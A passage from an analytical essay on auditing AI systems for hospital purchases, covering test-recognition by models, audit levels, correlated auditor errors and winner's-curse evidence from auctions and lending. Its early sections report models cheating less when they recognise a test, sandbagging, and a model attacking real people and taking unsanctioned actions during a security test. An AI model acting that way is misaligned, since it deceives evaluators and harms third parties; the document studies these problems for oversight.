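A single pass through the test cases can also miss errors that appear on a second attempt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted as correct only if the model was right every time, those five averaged 85.8%.

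Each family of questions grew out of one that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The questions are therefore harder for AI than ordinary work would be, and the results don't give a failure rate for a triage system. They do show that errors can be unevenly spread. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an audit made up mostly of written cases could miss the main weakness of a system that also reads scans.

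### Models that recognise a test

Large language models may behave differently in a test because they can recognise it as one, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than their predecessors. The study did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test.

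Evidence on behaviour is thinner. For the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison uses one hand-picked task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

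A change of that size would greatly weaken an auditor's evidence. A system that cheats 34% of the time has about a 1.6% chance of producing ten clean runs, so ten clean runs favour a system that never cheats over this one by a likelihood ratio of about 64. If the system cheats only 7% of the time under test, the ratio is about 2, and the auditor would need nearly 60 clean runs to reach 64. More testing can make up for a partial change like this one, but not for a system that always behaves well under test.

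*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

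In its system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic estimates that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for including almost no information on how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A buyer would need to know both to judge how informative a passed audit is.

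Awareness of being tested can also make a failed test harder to interpret, since a model may misbehave because it believes nothing real is at stake. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

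According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the institute's 43 runs. If every run carried that risk, an evaluator who stopped after five would have had a 31% chance of seeing none of these actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

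### What a proof certifies

Formal verification can be conclusive in a way that testing can't. Engineers state a property of a program exactly and prove mathematically that it holds for every permitted input, and a second program checks each step of the proof. For triage software, the property might be that a malformed record never crashes the program, or that a patient with missing vital signs never gets the lowest urgency. If the proof is valid and its assumptions hold, a program without the property could not have passed. Evaluation awareness makes no difference, because the proof covers inputs from both tests and real use.

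Nobody can write down an exact rule for which patients will deteriorate, so a proof of this kind doesn't show that the urgency scores are right, and it may be weak evidence about whether a system is worth deploying. If all good systems and 30% of bad ones have the proven property, the proof has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 for overall quality, slightly less than a pass from the standard auditor. The buyer can treat the proof as a conclusive pass only if no bad system has the property, which is plausible for a component with one narrow job but not for a whole triage system.

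*Frontier AI Auditing* also gives proofs a narrow role. At the highest level of assurance it proposes, auditors would use formally verified software to record where a model came from and how its developer trained it. The proofs would cover that software rather than the model's behaviour.

### Four levels of assurance

The same proposal sets out four levels of audit for companies that build the most advanced AI. They differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how much she takes on trust.

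| Level | Auditor's access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Use of the system for weeks or a few months, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Intentional concealment, abilities that are hard to elicit | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months of partial access to internals, documents and staff | Careless practice, cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud, problems in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
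| 3. High | Years of full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous checks on hardware and records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

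At level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the company tells her, so there is a limit to what a pass can show, as in the example of the system that always behaves well under test. At level 2, she also checks that the model she tested is the one the company deploys, and looks for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A level 4 pass comes closest to being conclusive, but according to the proposal, even that cannot be an absolute guarantee. The proposal's January 2026 estimate was that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

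Level 3 also depends on monitoring, which may be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Few buyers acting alone could justify paying for the upper levels. If a good deployment is worth $10 million, even a perfect audit is worth only $1.25 million to a low-cost hospital and $2 million to a high-cost one. The proposal is aimed at AI developers rather than hospitals, and one audit of a developer could inform thousands of buyers. If each buyer had to commission her own audit, most would have to settle for a weaker one.

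METR, a research nonprofit, evaluates AI models before release as an outsider with limited access. In June 2026, it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR 2026). To do so with tests alone, it would have needed more tasks that the model might fail, because a task that a model passes easily doesn't show what else the model can do.

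### Independence from the vendor

An auditor is independent of the vendor if the vendor neither controls her nor influences her income. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, distinguish between a developer's own auditors, outsiders the developer selects or pays, and outsiders with neither tie, such as public bodies. Their nine case studies, mostly of US industries, suggest that public bodies do more of the auditing where the information is sensitive and the possible harm to third parties is large, as in aviation. They add that the most independent auditors may be slower and less flexible than private firms. The case studies don't measure how well the audits work.

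The standard example assumes statistical independence, meaning that the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. Two public bodies that run the same flawed test may make the same mistakes, while two firms paid by a vendor may use different methods and be wrong about different systems. A tie to the vendor can still cause shared mistakes, for example if both firms rely on the vendor's data or lean towards passing its products.

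METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic (METR, 2026). It wrote the first draft of its summary and approved the final text after Anthropic had a chance to edit it. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, though METR also had access to the model for ten business days. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from automated AI research. This consistency is weaker evidence than it would be if METR had gathered all its data itself, because a mistake in Anthropic's figures could have misled both organizations.

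METR was open about these arrangements. It prepared its summary for Mythos 5.2 under similar terms, and the summary points readers to a later assessment that draws on much more internal information (METR, 2026).

### What happens when auditors share one signal

Akkar assumes that auditors make independent mistakes, but his model is easy to extend to auditors who don't. At the opposite extreme, every hospital's auditor runs the same test and gets the same result. A system that fails at Eastside also fails at Westside, so a second visit never leads to a sale. Any hospital that sees a pass therefore knows it is the first the vendor has visited, and can put the chance that the system is good at 80%, as a lone buyer would. Total surplus is the same as with a single audit, however many hospitals there are.

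The following figures are calculations from the model for three hospitals with one auditor each, not measurements of a real market.

| Auditors' mistakes | Who sees the reports | Surplus, low-cost case | Surplus, high-cost case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each hospital sees only its own | 0.311 | 0.052 |
| Identical | Each hospital sees only its own | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Independent | Every hospital sees all three | 0.323 | 0.148 |

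If the hospitals pool their reports, they deploy a system when it passes at least two of its three audits. In both cases, it then helps if the auditors' mistakes are independent, because each report adds information that the others lack.

When reports are private, a refused system has another chance to pass if the auditors are independent. Out of 100 good and 100 bad systems, three independent auditors lead to the deployment of 19 more good ones and 29 more bad ones than three identical auditors do. Only 40% of these extra deployments are good, which is enough to justify a cost of 0.25 but not one of 0.6. Even at a cost of 0.25, independence no longer raises welfare once there are eight hospitals.

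Most real auditors probably fall between full agreement and full independence. Suppose they all reach the same verdict on half of systems and independent verdicts on the rest. In the high-cost case with five hospitals, surplus is then 0.049, compared with zero if the auditors were fully independent. Some overlap between auditors can therefore protect buyers who keep their reports private.

Overlap between audits weakens pooled reports most when the same bad systems pass every audit. Three independent clean runs of 300 cases each would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 8,500. If one bad system in ten behaves well under any test, the combined ratio falls to just under 10, because those systems would pass all three audits. Buyers who treated the reports as independent would then be far too confident.

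### Do AI evaluators make the same mistakes?

There is little direct evidence on how often two auditors of the same AI system err together. The incident at AISI is one of the few cases with two public investigations, one by the institute and one by the developer. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be due to better training or better recognition of tests. If training is the reason, a newer model's clean run is reasonable evidence that it will behave well outside tests, but the same run is much weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, even though both investigators saw the same good behaviour.

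Shared tools are a likely source of shared mistakes, because a flaw in a common test misleads everyone who uses it. Li and colleagues built their benchmark to work with any test written for Inspect, a common framework for evaluating AI models, and Stein and colleagues encourage public AI safety institutes to support standards of this kind. Common tools would still help with the problem Chowdhury and Brown described, that each firm's tests produce numbers nobody else can compare.

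Auditors may also make the same mistakes because they use similar AI models to grade results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studies whether different language models agree with one another more than they agree with the truth, and simulates employers who screen applicants with the same model or with different ones. But a claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions she compares, as Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Many models may get a question wrong just because it is difficult.

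The same is true of audits. Suppose half of bad systems have an obvious flaw, which each auditor misses 5% of the time, and half have a subtle one, which each auditor misses 35% of the time. Each auditor then passes 20% of bad systems overall, as in the standard example. Even if two auditors work separately and share no tools, data or staff, they both pass 6.25% of bad systems, rather than the 4% that independence would imply, because both are more likely to miss subtle flaws.

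*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for several teams "with no shared dependencies" at its highest level. That would remove the overlap from common methods, but not the overlap from flaws that are hard for anyone to find.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Research on hiring and lending has studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. This research begins with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower total welfare, because it makes everyone's mistakes coincide. Noisier but independent evaluators can produce higher welfare.

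This seems to contradict the high-cost example, where identical auditors are better than independent ones. The difference is whether a buyer can choose nothing. Suppose two employers hire in turn from the same pool, each filling one job. If they share a ranking, the second hires the first one's runner-up. If the second has her own evaluator, she gets a fresh opinion on who is best among those left, but she still fills one job. A hospital can decline to buy a triage system, so fresh opinions change how many systems are used as well as which ones. In the standard example with three hospitals, 50% of systems are deployed when audits are identical and 74% when they are independent.

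In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) see little reason to expect this effect in the labour market. Critics of monoculture worry that one shared algorithm will shut some applicants out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. Using many algorithms raises an applicant's chance of being hired if every employer hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but only because the number of jobs then increases. In the market for a single AI system, however, buyers do apply a threshold, and the number of deployments isn't fixed.

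Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. Several diverse algorithms contain more information, provided the shared one is no better than each of the others. An ensemble, which combines the diverse algorithms into one, can do at least as well as using them separately. The comparison between private and pooled audits is the same, and the high-cost figures of 0.052 and 0.148 also favor pooling. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such an ensemble is feasible in practice.

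Estimates of the harm from monoculture also vary with the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare that a hiring market can lose when employers share advice, and concludes that the danger to overall welfare doesn't seem grave. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites work showing that equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases. If equally accurate audits also disagree, buyers who pool their reports could gain from using different auditors without losing accuracy, but the same diversity could hurt high-cost buyers who keep their reports private.

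## Do auctions and lending markets show the same effect?

Suppose the vendor invites all the hospitals to bid at once for his single installation instead of calling on them one by one. Economists call this a common-value auction if the installation would be worth the same to every hospital but none of them knows how much. More bidders can lower surplus in these auctions too. Auctions and loans also provide data on bids, prices and losses that AI purchases lack.

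### What the winner of an auction learns

Suppose an object is worth 100 to everyone, and each bidder's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 90 and 110. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of three estimates averages 105, and the highest of nine averages 108. The more rivals a bidder has, the further below her own estimate she needs to bid to avoid overpaying.

Akkar notes that the winner of an auction learns that her signal was the highest of all, while a buyer in his market learns only that hers was the highest among the buyers the vendor has visited so far. In the two-hospital example, a system that passes has a 50% chance of being good if the buyer knows that the other hospital refused it, but 73% if she only suspects a refusal. A lone bidder in an auction is closer to knowing that the others refused, so she has more reason to be cautious than a buyer in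 Akkar's market.

Robert Wilson in 1977 and Paul Milgrom in 1979 studied whether the winning bid in a sealed-bid auction approaches the object's true value as the number of bidders grows. If the value can take only two levels, the winning bid approaches it exactly when the likelihood ratios of bidders' signals have no upper limit. For an audit with a finite number of possible findings, this condition requires one of them to be a conclusive pass. Akkar's condition for a large market to reach the full-information surplus is the same.

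The two kinds of market differ when the condition fails. In a large version of Akkar's market, a sale reveals either nothing about quality or only that the expected gain from trade is zero, whereas the winning bid in a large auction can still come close to the true value. Later work found that in an ascending auction, where bidders watch one another drop out, the price reflects all the bidders' information even without the condition.

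A price that reveals the value doesn't necessarily raise total surplus. If the object already exists, is worth the same to everyone and always sells, total surplus is the same no matter who wins or what they pay. Information raises surplus only if it can prevent a bad trade or make a good one possible.

In Michael Riordan's 1993 model of bank lending, several banks privately assess one borrower, whose project may be good or bad, and bid by naming the repayment they require. Eggenberger (2006), in *Bank Competition and Capital Allocation*, explains that a bank bids only if its assessment is above a cut-off, which rises with the number of banks because of the winner's curse. Adding banks therefore makes each one stricter but also gives the borrower more chances of getting a loan, so it can raise or lower the rates of the two possible errors, refusing a good project and funding a bad one.

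An extra bidder can therefore lower surplus, but doesn't always. Riordan gave two reasons to expect harm. The market's way of selecting loans may become less informative about their quality, and banks that are already too conservative may become more so.

### Informational black holes

Axelson and Makarov (2023) show in *Informational black holes in financial markets* how competition can keep information that some investors already have from reaching anyone else. Investors with less favourable opinions of a project don't bid to fund it, because their offers would succeed only when it wasn't worth funding. Nobody else then learns what they knew.

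The 2020 draft uses the example of a project that costs 1 million and is equally likely to return 2 million or nothing. An investor who examines a good project always likes it, and one who examines a bad project likes it half the time. With one investor, a favourable opinion raises the chance that the project is good from one-half to two-thirds, so she funds it. Expected surplus is 250,000. If two investors compared opinions and funded only the projects they both liked, expected surplus would be 375,000.

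Competing investors don't achieve this. If both bid, each can tell that the other likes the project, and competition gives the whole gain to the entrepreneur. An investor can therefore profit only when she is the sole bidder. But if investors bid on every project they liked, a sole bidder would know that the other investor had disliked the project. Since investors never dislike good projects, it would certainly be bad. This strategy would therefore lose money if bidding had even a tiny cost.

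In equilibrium, each investor bids on two-thirds of the projects she likes. A sole bidder then breaks even, because her rival may have liked the project and still not bid. Eight-ninths of good projects and five-ninths of bad ones get funding, so surplus is about 167,000, a third less than with one investor. As the number of investors grows, surplus falls towards 125,000, even though the investors could identify good projects almost perfectly by pooling their opinions.

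The result depends on several assumptions:

- Funding a bad project loses money, and the investors can decline to fund it.
- Investors' signals are independent given the project's quality, and no signal is conclusive evidence that a project is good.
- An investor can profit only from good projects, so she can't make money by betting against a bad one.
- Competition leaves nothing for the least optimistic bidder when someone else bids too.
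- Equilibria must survive a tiny cost of bidding.

The last assumption rules out a much better outcome. If bidding were free, investors could bid on every project they liked, and the entrepreneur could go ahead only if all of them bid. This would use all their information, but no investor would make a profit, so even the smallest bidding cost would keep them away.

The loss arises when the winner's curse keeps people from bidding and their information would have helped decide whether to start the project. The curse alone doesn't produce the loss, since in a standard auction of an existing asset, the seller's revenue approaches its maximum as the number of bidders grows.

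Whether another investor helps depends on how much better the marginal accepted project is than the rejected ones. Axelson and Makarov measure this with the ratio

$$R(s)=\frac{f_G(s)/F_G(s)}{f_B(s)/F_B(s)},$$

where F_G(s) is the chance that a good project produces a signal of s or lower, f_G(s) is the corresponding density, and F_B and f_B are the same quantities for a bad project. If R rises with s from the cut-off for a single investor upwards, each extra investor raises surplus. If R falls beyond the cut-off for some number of investors, surplus is highest with no more than that number. With pass-or-fail audits, R eventually falls, because every pass is equally strong evidence.

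### The same auction for an AI system

Axelson and Makarov's model also works for hospitals bidding for a single installation, and the following figures apply it to the standard example. Each hospital whose auditor passes the system bids with the probability at which a sole bidder would break even. If a sole bidder would profit even when all of these hospitals bid, they all do.

| Hospitals | Low cost, visited in turn | Low cost, all bid at once | High cost, visited in turn | High cost, all bid at once |
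|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 0.301 | 0.306 | 0.023 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.303 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Limit as the number grows | 0.250 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.062 |

Surplus peaks at the same number of hospitals in both markets, but after the peak it falls more slowly in the auction and never drops to the no-information level. With five high-cost hospitals, each bids after only about 34% of passes in the auction, but buys after 98.6% of passes when the vendor visits hospitals in turn.

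The auction does better because a hospital deciding whether to bid has to consider what happens if no other hospital bids. Akkar's regulator would like buyers to reason this way, as if everyone else had refused. In this example, no other buying rule shared by all the hospitals would give a higher surplus, as long as each acted on its own report. Surplus still falls as hospitals enter because no hospital gives way to the others. A single high-cost hospital would produce a surplus of 0.100, more than any larger group bidding against one another.

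Sellers may prefer more bidders than the number that maximizes surplus. In one of Axelson and Makarov's examples, where signals vary continuously, surplus is highest with two investors, but the entrepreneur's revenue is highest with 13 because competition raises her share of the surplus. If investors can enter freely, 15 do so at the example's information costs. Slightly higher costs would keep the fifteenth out, which would benefit the entrepreneur and the other 14 investors and leave the fifteenth no worse off.

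### Evidence from construction contracts

In an auction for a construction contract, the lowest bid wins, so the winner's curse falls on the firm that most underestimates the cost. When there are more competitors, each firm accepts a smaller profit margin, which lowers its bid, but it also raises its cost estimate to allow for the curse, which raises its bid.

In *Increasing Competition and the Winner's Curse*, Hong and Shum (2002) used bids for New Jersey transportation contracts from 1989 to 1997 to estimate how much of a project's cost was common to all firms and how much was particular to each. In the 2001 version, they calculated that for a large subset of the contracts, going from three bidders to six would raise the median price the state paid by about 15%. The winner's curse was especially strong for highway work, where costs were almost entirely common.

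The 15% comes from an estimated model, not from an experiment that varied the number of bidders, so it depends on the model being right. It also measures price, not surplus, and if the road gets built either way at the same real cost, a higher price only moves money from taxpayers to a contractor.

The winner's curse is hard to tell apart from other reasons for cautious bidding. Somaini observed in an early draft that large firms did not bid lower on projects near their competitors' plants, where competition should be stronger. The firms could have been responding to the curse, but the same pattern could also appear if each firm knew its own cost and the firms' costs tended to rise and fall together.

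De Silva and Rosa (2023), in *Winner's Curse and Entry in Highway Procurement*, also modelled firms' decisions about whether to bid, using Oklahoma bridge contracts from 1997 to 1999. Bridge work is uncertain because a firm may not know the state of the soil until it digs. De Silva and Rosa estimate that removing this uncertainty would have raised the number of bidders on a typical project by 4.6% and cut the lowest bid by 4.4%. Limiting each auction to three bidders would have lowered the state's costs by 3.4% and made the auctions more efficient.

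De Silva and Rosa therefore come closer than Hong and Shum to measuring surplus, although their efficiency gain is also simulated. The simulation relies on assumptions about how costs are distributed and leaves out the renegotiation that sometimes follows a contract. They also describe a contrary result from Somaini (2020), *Identification in Auction Models with Interdependent Costs*, which found that restricting the number of bidders weakened the winner's curse, but not enough to lower what the buyer paid overall.

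### Bidders in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the object's true value and doesn't have to infer it from bids. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, drew a value at random, gave each participant a private estimate within a known distance of it, and had them bid for real money. Experienced bidders generally made profits in groups of three or four but lost money in groups of six or seven. The larger groups bid more aggressively, although they needed to bid more cautiously to avoid the winner's curse.

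One objection was that participants gambled recklessly because the experimenter wouldn't make them pay losses beyond their starting balance. *The Winner's Curse: Experiments with Buyers and with Sellers* (Lind and Plott, 1991) removed this incentive and still found the curse. The stakes were still small compared with a hospital's purchase, and the participants were not professional buyers with advisers. We can also learn little about surplus from these experiments, because the object was worth the same to every bidder and someone always bought it.

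The results cast doubt on Akkar's assumption that buyers correctly allow for earlier refusals. Suppose high-cost hospitals ignore those refusals and buy every system that passes its audit, believing it has an 80% chance of being good. With five hospitals visited in turn, total surplus is about −0.002, and with ten it is −0.068. Akkar's guarantee that private audits never leave buyers worse off than no audits therefore holds only if buyers avoid a mistake that experienced bidders made in the laboratory.

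Professional lenders may make similar mistakes. In *The Winner's Curse*, Kick, Pausch and Ruprecht (2015) used ideas from auction theory and banking to study German banks, and concluded that overoptimism led to excessive lending and later to abnormal write-offs.

### Bank losses and the number of lenders

Bank lending is closer to Akkar's model than construction is, because refused borrowers can apply elsewhere and some loans should never be made. Akkar cites the collapse of the British bank HBOS, which regulators blamed partly on the bank attracting borrowers that better-established banks had turned away.

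Shaffer (1997) published the first empirical evidence of this effect in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*. He compared the loan losses of 2,864 established US banks in 1990, each operating in a single metropolitan area, while controlling for differences in education, employment and bank staffing. Losses were higher where there were more banks. Banks wrote off about 1% of their loans on average. In his better-fitting estimate, going from five banks to six raised that share by 0.027 percentage points, and going from nine to ten raised it by 0.016 points.

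Shaffer also followed new banks from 1986 to 1995, using about 475,000 quarterly observations. A new bank's potential customers include the backlog of borrowers whom every existing bank has refused, so it should suffer larger losses. In their first year, new banks wrote off less than established ones, perhaps because their loans had not had time to go bad. They wrote off roughly twice as much as established banks in their third to sixth years, and between 37% and 56% more in their seventh to ninth.

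Other explanations are possible. Banks in crowded markets may lend more aggressively to win business, and new banks may be less skilled, although US regulators required them to hire experienced staff for key positions. Shaffer acknowledges that his data can't distinguish between these explanations. The number of banks and the control variables together explained less than 2% of the variation in losses.

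Shaffer's breakdown by type of loan gives some further support to adverse selection as the explanation. The number of banks had a clear effect on losses from commercial loans but not from consumer loans. Consumer lenders mostly consulted the same credit records and often used the same scoring formulas, so an applicant refused by one lender was less likely to get a loan from another. He cautions that other differences between the loan types, such as collateral and markets that extend beyond one city, could also explain this result.

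He calculates that with 20 banks, a shared test that is right 53% of the time produces the same loss rate as independent tests that are right 90% of the time. The surplus can still differ. Under the shared test, nearly half of good borrowers are refused and 47% of bad ones get a loan. Under independent tests, almost all good borrowers get a loan, but so do 88% of bad ones. Which produces more surplus depends on how much a good loan gains and a bad one loses.

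Bank losses were higher in metropolitan areas with more banks, but household incomes there also grew faster between 1979 and 1989. One extra bank in an area with five was associated with 0.62 to 0.72 percentage points more growth over the decade. Growing areas may attract banks, so this doesn't show that extra lending raised surplus, but it is a good reason not to treat higher bank losses as proof that surplus fell.

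Eggenberger's survey of the banking literature finds a similar contrast. Theoretical models tend to predict that competition worsens the choice of which projects get funding, while empirical studies tend to find benefits. He suggests that competition makes managers work harder, an effect that most of the models leave out.

### Car loans and mortgages

Competition can also change how much information lenders collect. *Competition and Selection in Credit Markets* (Yannelis and Zhang, 2021) uses administrative credit records to study car loans to borrowers with poor credit. They argue that a good screening system costs about the same no matter how many loans a lender makes. With more competitors, each lender makes fewer loans and has less reason to pay for such a system. All lenders then face riskier borrowers, and interest rates can rise.

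Chicago Booth's *When It Comes to Subprime Car Loans, Competition Drives Rates Up* reports no evidence that interest rates rose as the market became more concentrated, particularly for borrowers with poor credit. The researchers suggest that regulators might tolerate some concentration in such markets. But they measured interest rates, and a lower average rate could partly reflect lenders refusing more applicants. It doesn't show whether the refused loans would have been worth making.

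This evidence supports Akkar's conclusion less than it first appears to. In his model, extra buyers bring more information, but the market uses it badly. In Yannelis and Zhang's model, extra lenders reduce the information collected, so helping each lender screen better might solve the problem. The equivalent problem for AI systems would be that a vendor's potential customers each commission a cheaper audit because none expects to use the audit often.

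Other work on lending finds similar price effects. Cesare Fracassi found that interest rates were 0.07 percentage points higher for every six additional banks in a US county, according to Texas McCombs' *More Banks Mean Higher Costs for Borrowers*. This may depend on the cost of screening. In the model in *Screening, Bidding, and the Loan Market Tightness*, if screening is cheap, more banks can worsen the winner's curse so much that fewer of them screen and compete, and rates rise. If screening is expensive, the opposite happens.

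Mortgage records provide more direct evidence about what a long search implies. *Searching for Approval* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) combines data on how often US borrowers looked for a mortgage with lenders' decisions on applications. The borrowers who searched most paid higher rates than those who searched less, although in an ordinary market shopping around should lead to better prices. The researchers attribute the higher rates to lenders turning down risky applicants, who then have to keep looking.

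A hospital should make the same inference about a vendor who is still looking for a buyer. The study doesn't show that refusals cause harm, since borrowers who apply to many lenders may have been riskier from the start. It also doesn't measure how surplus changes with the number of lenders. As Akkar notes, US credit scores don't show a borrower's recent applications, although lenders in some countries can consult registries that record them.

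Default rates are an equally unreliable guide to welfare. *Screening with Price and Data* models an online lender that screens applicants using both prices and data, and finds that better data can raise default rates. A lender that can tell risky borrowers apart more accurately may profitably lend to more of them.

### What happened when Chile deleted default records

In February 2012, a new law made Chile's credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, a fifth of the country's adults. It applied to anyone whose recorded defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, or about $5,000. Banks could still see these people's defaults on loans from any bank, but could no longer see their defaults on other debts, such as store credit cards.

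In *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) had access to the deleted records as well as data on every bank borrower in Chile. They trained a model to predict each borrower's cost to lenders with and without the deleted records. They then compared borrowing by people who now looked safer or riskier with borrowing by people whose predicted cost hadn't changed. The three groups had followed similar trends before the law.

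Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people who now looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who now looked riskier. The second group was larger, so total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million over six months. People with clean records but low incomes and short borrowing histories lost the most, because lenders could no longer distinguish them from people who had defaulted.

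Liberman and colleagues also estimate surplus, which few of the other studies attempt. They found that the deletion increased the losses from adverse selection by 72%. For this figure, they assumed that lenders charge exactly their average cost, and they did not observe interest rates on individual loans. They still found a loss when they allowed for a wide range of profit margins.

Chile's experience does not contradict Akkar's result, because the deleted records were visible to all lenders. Removing them was like withdrawing a public report on each AI system rather than reducing the number or accuracy of private audits. The study is some evidence that shared information can be valuable, but not evidence about whether another private report would help.

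### What carries over to AI purchases

None of these studies directly measures how total surplus changes when private buyers become more numerous or better informed, which is what Akkar's theorems address. The evidence is strongest for one step in his argument, that an applicant whom others have refused tends to be a worse risk. It is weaker on whether an extra buyer makes the market as a whole worse off.

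Commercial loans are probably the closest match to AI systems. A bank considering a business loan usually relies on its own assessment, as a hospital relies on its own audit, and both can lose money by accepting. The main difference is that most borrowers want one loan for one project, while a vendor can license the same software to many hospitals. We therefore can't use Shaffer's percentages to estimate how much a hospital should expect to lose.

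His results for new banks suggest a risk for organisations buying AI for the first time, because a vendor with an unsold system has a strong incentive to try a new customer. In the standard example, a system that two hospitals have refused after failed audits has about a 6% chance of being good. A pass from the newcomer's auditor raises that to 20%, which is still too low for even a low-cost hospital to buy. A newcomer that assumed it was seeing an ordinary mix of systems would put the chance at 80% after the same pass.

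Construction auctions resemble a different kind of AI purchase, in which a hospital publishes a request and vendors compete for the contract. These vendors face the winner's curse. The lowest bidder may have most underestimated the work of connecting its software to the hospital's records, and it may later ask for more money or cut back on support. A hospital can have this problem even if every vendor's software is equally good.

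Axelson and Makarov find that the loss from competition disappears in a large market if the number of winning investors grows in proportion to the number of bidders. An investor who is one of many winners has less reason to think she was the most optimistic. This agrees with the earlier finding that private audits do little harm when a vendor has enough engineers to install his system in every hospital that wants it.

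They also show that surplus is higher if investors commit before some of the uncertainty is resolved, provided they can still cancel the project afterwards. A hospital could get a similar benefit from a contract with a trial period. Suppose a high-cost hospital spends 0.1 on a trial that reveals whether the system is good, and spends the other 0.5 only if it is. The hospital then needs only a 20% chance of a good system to start the trial, compared with 60% to buy outright. With three hospitals bidding at once, surplus rises from 0.076 to 0.174, partly because the trial catches bad systems and partly because hospitals no longer stay out after a pass.

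## What if the vendor chooses the auditors and decides which reports to show?

So far, each hospital has commissioned its own audit and read the whole report. Vendors also commission audits, and a vendor with several reports can show a hospital the best one without mentioning the others. Even a hospital with no rivals then faces the problem of hidden refusals, with unseen failed reports in place of other hospitals' decisions not to buy.

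### The best of several audits

Suppose a vendor hires k auditors from the standard example, who make their mistakes independently, and shows the hospital one pass if he gets one. A good system fails all k audits with probability 0.2^k and a bad one with probability 0.8^k. The pass that the hospital sees therefore has a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{1-0.2^{\,k}}{1-0.8^{\,k}}.$$

The surplus figures below are for a single high-cost hospital.

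| Audits commissioned (k) | Likelihood ratio of the pass shown | Chance that the system is good | Surplus if the hospital knows k | Surplus if it believes k is one | Surplus if it sees every report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 80.0% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 72.7% | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 67.0% | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 62.8% | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.156 |
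| 5 | 1.49 | 59.8% | 0 | −0.002 | 0.171 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 52.8% | 0 | −0.068 | 0.192 |

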